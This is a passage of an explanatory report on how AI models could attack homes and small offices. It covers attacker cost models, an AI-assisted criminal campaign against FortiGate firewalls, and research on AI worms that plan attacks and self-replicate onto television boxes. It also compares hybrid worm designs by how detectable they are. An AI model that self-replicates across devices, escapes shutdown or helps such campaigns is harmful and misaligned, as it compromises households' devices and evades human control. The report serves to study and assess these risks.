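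A small office can have the disadvantages of both a home and a company. Its remote-access service and shared storage give an attacker routes that most homes lack, and its owner has no more time to maintain them than a family has to maintain its camera. If those services are exposed to the internet and out of date, an attacker can reach the office the same way they would reach a company, and nobody is there to notice the 15 hours of attempts.

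## What changes when the target is any home and not one chosen home?

Suppose that 10% of homes have a weakness an AI model could use from the internet, and that the model gets in 90% of the time when the weakness is there. Both numbers are invented. An attacker who wants to break into one chosen home then succeeds with a probability of

0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

or 9%. An attacker who tries the same model on 10,000 homes can expect to get into about 900. If each attempt costs $5, the campaign costs $50,000, or about $56 per compromised home.

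An attacker who targets one chosen home has a 9% chance of getting in and will probably fail. An attacker who will accept any home has the same 9% chance at each one, but a better than 90% chance of getting into at least one after trying 25.

An attacker who will accept any home also usually wants less from each one. A hijacked television box can relay traffic or help knock a website offline no matter whose home it is in. The attacker only needs to control that one device, so they can skip the difficult move from the box to the family's laptop.

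### What each home costs the attacker

In the earlier formula, *q* was the probability that a route is open and *p* the chance that one try works if it is. If each attempt costs *c*, the average cost per compromised home is

*c* ÷ (*q* × *p*)

A better model raises *p* because it writes fewer faulty exploits and recovers from more of its mistakes. But in this example, raising *p* from 90% to 99% lowers the cost only from $56 to $51.

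A better model also raises *q*, even if the homes stay the same, because *q* depends on which weaknesses the attacker can use. A flaw in an unfamiliar camera doesn't help a model that can't work out how the camera operates. If a stronger model could use weaknesses in 20% of homes, the same campaign would yield 1,800 homes at $28 each.

Better settings lower *q*. Switching off remote administration or deleting an old port forwarding rule closes that route to every model, however capable. If enough households did this that the share of vulnerable homes halved to 5%, the attacker would get into 450 homes at a cost of $111 each.

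The attacker can save far more by skipping homes that have no usable weakness. Attacks on those 9,000 homes account for $45,000 of the $50,000. Suppose a quick scan costs 5 cents per home and correctly picks out the other 1,000. The attacker then spends $500 on scanning and $5,000 on attacks, or about $6 per compromised home. Real scans make mistakes, so the saving would be smaller, but ordinary software can do the scanning so that the model works only on promising targets.

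The share of vulnerable homes can also change suddenly, because many homes have the same model of router. If someone finds a zero-day that works from the internet on a popular model, every home with that router becomes vulnerable at once, including the well-kept ones. To an attacker who will accept any home, one such flaw could be more useful than thousands of forgotten port forwarding rules.

### Six hundred firewalls

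A criminal campaign in early 2026 followed this pattern. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's security team, describes a Russian-speaking intruder, or possibly a small group, who got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A FortiGate is a business firewall that often also serves as the router and lets staff connect from home.

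The intruder scanned the internet for firewall management pages that anyone could open, then tried commonly reused passwords. The accounts the intruder got into had no second login step. Amazon saw no sign that the intruder had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The intruder used the same weaknesses described earlier, an exposed administration page and a weak password, on more expensive equipment.

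Each firewall's settings file contained passwords for remote access and the layout of the network behind it. With these, the intruder could log in as a member of staff and explore the network. In several organisations, the intruder took over Active Directory and copied all the login credentials it held. The intruder also targeted backup servers, a common step before locking a victim's files and demanding payment, though AWS doesn't report that any victim received a demand.

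The intruder therefore started on the internet, took control of the device at the edge of the network, and in some cases reached the computers and accounts behind it. No published test on home networks covered that whole route. But a person directed the campaign, and anyone who guessed the device's password could already get in.

The intruder used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write scripts and sort the stolen files. In one case, the intruder gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to get further into it. AWS rates the intruder's skill as low to medium and says that a campaign of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the work inside the networks but less convincing for the first step, because simple scripts have tried common passwords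 on exposed login pages for years. AWS doesn't estimate how many of the 600 firewalls such a script would have opened by itself.

The intruder mostly failed against better-defended targets. Its notes list services that had already been patched, closed ports, and flaws that didn't apply to the target's operating system. The AI services produced technically accurate commands, but the intruder couldn't repair a failed exploit or adapt when a network differed from the plan. Most of these failures were structural, meaning that another try wouldn't fix them, and the intruder responded by moving on to easier victims.

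AWS could describe all this because the intruder had left attack plans, victims' data and source code on a server that anyone could read. This is better evidence than most reports of AI-assisted crime offer, but it comes from a careless criminal, and more careful ones may be harder to study. Some of the 600 firewalls belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer than 600 victims. AWS doesn't say how many login pages the intruder tried, so there is no success rate to compare with the invented 9%.

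### A worm that plans its own attacks

The FortiGate intruder had to steer the work in each network, which limits how many victims one person can handle. A worm has no such limit because it copies itself from machine to machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether a worm could use a model to plan a different attack for each machine it reached. The team, led from the University of Toronto, used an unmodified open model from 2025 that was small enough to run on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

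The target was a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines. They ran Linux or Windows and imitated servers, office computers and smart devices. The researchers had planted at least one weakness on each, such as a default password or a known, unpatched flaw. None of the machines had antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm started on a compromised machine inside the network with no information about the others, and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated this 15 times.

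| Stage reached | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| The worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| It gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| It installed a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure appears to count only the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified. The worm exploited 70% of all 33 machines.

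The worm was better at planning attacks than at carrying them out. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, and two-thirds of the failures came from badly written attack code, even though the worm had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable method. Different copies of the worm kept returning to machines that earlier attempts had failed to exploit, so it eventually controlled many more than 44% of the machines. The model tended to persist with hopeless approaches, so the scaffold counted its failures and forced it to try another idea or another machine.

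The researchers also tested three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up public information about these flaws while it ran, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It used no zero-days in any of the tests. An owner who installed fixes promptly would still have stopped those attacks, but the result suggests that owners may come to have only days to install them.

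These rates don't apply to homes in general, because every machine on the network had a weakness. The network was also flat, like most home networks, but the worm never had to get through each family's router to spread from one home to another. In a summary for the public, Guan and colleagues call their network a worst case and say even basic separation would have substantially limited the worm.

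The worm also needed computing power that homes don't have. Its model ran on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming computer has. Copies on smaller machines sent prompts to a machine with a suitable GPU and acted on the replies. In the main runs, the researchers supplied the GPUs from a shared pool, so the worm didn't have to set up the model on machines it had broken into. In a separate test of that setup step, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

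Guan and colleagues argue that such a worm would cost its owner nothing for each new infection, because the victims would pay for the computing. That would reduce *c* in the formula to zero, and the attacker would have no reason to skip any home, however unlikely it was to have a weakness or anything worth stealing. But a worm that spread only through cameras and television boxes would never gain access to a GPU of that size, so someone would still have to provide one.

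### Fifteen television boxes

Anthropic's October study examined whether cheap household devices could do the computing themselves. The paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), describes the worm experiment mentioned at the start of this report. Such a worm would also need to run a model on weak hardware and set that model up on an unfamiliar device, and the paper describes tests of both.

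For the first test, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the connected boxes jointly ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with about 26 billion parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a word every three or four seconds.

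At that speed, the boxes would produce about 34,000 tokens a day. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardest simulated network used 73.1 million tokens, which would take the boxes nearly six years. The actual time would be shorter, because much of that total is text the model reads, and reading is faster than writing. Easy attacks need far fewer tokens. The agents that attacked the deliberately weak virtual router used fewer than 6,000 for all ten attacks, which the boxes could produce in about four hours. However, those agents used a much stronger model, and a small one might not manage the same attacks.

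The 15 boxes were also on one local network. Few homes have that many, so a real worm would have to split the model across several homes and send every intermediate result over the internet, which would probably make it even slower.

In the second test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware, from small developer boards to Mac computers. This is evidence of adaptation, because most malicious programs work only on the devices their authors prepared for. But most of the tested hardware was far more powerful than a television box. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that the same setup work would take 28 to 51 hours at the boxes' speed with Qwen3.5-9B, and 71 to 150 hours with the larger model.

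In the worm experiment, GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. It got in through a debugging port that the researchers had deliberately left open without a login. Many of the boxes in the Kimwolf botnet had the same opening, so the test setup is realistic for that kind of device.

### The model that could do it didn't fit

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. It was too large to run on the emulated devices, so it directed the worm from a separate server. The worm installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device, but that model didn't make the worm's decisions.

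The television boxes in the first test had 4 gigabytes of memory each, so it would take at least 250 of them just to hold GLM-5.2. The models that did fit could complete many of the steps individually but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. None of the other open models Anthropic tried finished the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing them. So nobody has shown a worm that runs entirely on household devices and spreads by its own reasoning.

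The gap may be narrower than these results suggest. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters broke into a server through a flawed web application and set up a working copy of itself there in 33% of attempts. The model had a data-centre GPU to run on, and the researchers had planted the flaws. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly". Still, a model of about the size that the television boxes could run completed a whole sequence, including some hacking. So size alone may not explain why the other open models failed in Anthropic's worm experiment, although that experiment set a different task.

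Small models may also improve without new training. Scripps News reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, when copies received notes from earlier attempts, their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. A worm could easily pass on such notes, because a page of text is tiny compared with a model.

### By the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They write that small models that spread by themselves "may be possible soon after".

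The forecast is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many general tests. A small model could match GLM-5.2 on that index and still be less reliable over a long series of steps. GLM-5.2 itself looked comparable to several leading models on Irregular's limited tasks but solved none of the scenarios. Matching GLM-5.2 in this experiment would also show only that a model could spread between devices with an open port and no password, so the forecast could come true even if the model could not break into a camera with a good password.

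Speed would remain a problem. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of combined agent time, even at the fastest setup speed, though copies of the worm would work at the same time. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, a worm would need 21 doublings, or about nine weeks, to go from one device to two million.

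A worm grows this way only if each infected device infects more than one other, on average, before the worm loses access to it. Suppose a copy needs four days to infect another device. If families leave an infected device running for ten days, it infects two or three others and the worm spreads, but if they restart or unplug it after three days, the worm dies out. Conventional malware is much less sensitive to how long devices stay running because it needs only seconds on each one.

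Anthropic estimates that a network with as many devices as Kimwolf had could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with a total output equal to that of roughly 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. Tom's Hardware finds this unimpressive, and it is little computing power for such a large network, but each copy, though slow, could attack a different house.

Outside experts disagreed about how much the study proved. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called it an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". He said that running a small model on cheap televisions wasn't a security crisis. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because it might be impossible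 to shut down a worm from any single place if it improvised its attacks and ran on many devices.

Martin's criticism is fair if the study is meant to support what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a month earlier, that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet within a year or sooner. The experiments don't show anything close to that. The study's claim is more limited, and The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes its admission that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

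Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the possibility is reasonable to consider but that nobody knows how likely it is. The experiments don't show how likely it is because they measured whether a model could complete certain steps. The likelihood also depends on how many homes have an open route and whether anyone releases such a worm.

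### What ordinary botnets already do

Criminals have built botnets for decades without AI. They usually target poorly secured television boxes, appliances and cameras, and use them to send spam, spread malware and flood websites with traffic, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) therefore describes the threat in Anthropic's study as less novel than it seems.

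When a weakness is already well known, a conventional program is much better than a model at exploiting it. According to Tom's Hardware, a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. A few lines of ordinary code can enter a television box that has no password, so there is no need for a model to spend hours deciding how to do it.

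A conventional attack program fails when a device differs from what the program's author expected. WannaCry, a worm that locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, relied on one flaw in Windows, so computers with the fix were safe. Somebody has to study each new kind of device and write a new attack for it, which is worthwhile only if enough people own that device.

Suppose 200 homes have the same obscure brand of camera. A professional who charges $60 an hour, the rate in the Stanford study, might need 40 hours to find a way in. That comes to $2,400, or $12 per camera. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost about $260 per successful exploit with the standard defences off, which would come to $1.30 per camera. The real figure would probably be higher, since the model in that test started with the source code and a known flaw. But if a million homes had the camera, even the professional's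 work would cost less than a cent per home, and the model's lower price would hardly matter.

Cheap models therefore make the most difference to uncommon devices, which used to be safer because nobody had a reason to study them. This is the other way better models raise *q*. Zhou and Freeman similarly expect agents to be willing to put effort into cheap gadgets that human attackers wouldn't bother with. Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that hijacked appliances were not a new risk and that AI added speed and scale. The experiments support his claim about speed if he meant how quickly an attacker can prepare for an unfamiliar device. They don't support it for devices that criminals already know how to attack, because the AI worms were far slower than conventional ones.

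### Where to put the model

Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid attack, in which ordinary code handles the routine steps and an AI model takes over when something unexpected happens. The model can stay on a server that the attacker controls or rents, so it doesn't have to travel with the code.

| | Fixed program | Fixed program with a model on a server | Model running on the hijacked devices |
|---|---|---|---|
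| A familiar device | Takes seconds | Takes seconds, with no need for the model | Takes seconds to enter, but up to days to set up the model |
| An unfamiliar device | Usually fails | May find a way in, then reuse it on every similar device | May find a way in, very slowly |
| Extra traffic in the home | Little | Little | Gigabytes for each device that stores part of a model |
| How to stop it | Fix the flaws it uses, or seize its control servers | The same, or shut down the server with the model | Clean or disconnect the devices themselves |

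The hybrid looks the most practical for now. It doesn't depend on small models improving, because its server can run a model capable enough to finish the task, as GLM-5.2 did in Anthropic's experiment. However, a hosting company or the police can shut the server down. A worm that carried its own model would avoid this risk but would be slow and conspicuous.

TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes this trade-off as an advantage for defenders. Sending several gigabytes to each newly infected device creates easily recognised traffic, and a worm that sends less has to spread more slowly. O'Reilly made the same point about Palisade's experiment, saying that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be noisy.

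A company's security team might notice that. A family that streams films every evening probably wouldn't, and few families would suspect the television box if a film kept stopping. Their internet provider is more likely to notice, because it can see thousands of homes start downloading the same large files or sending each other the same unusual traffic. The hybrid would be much harder for the provider to detect, since a few commands to one camera look much like the messages the camera already exchanges with its maker.
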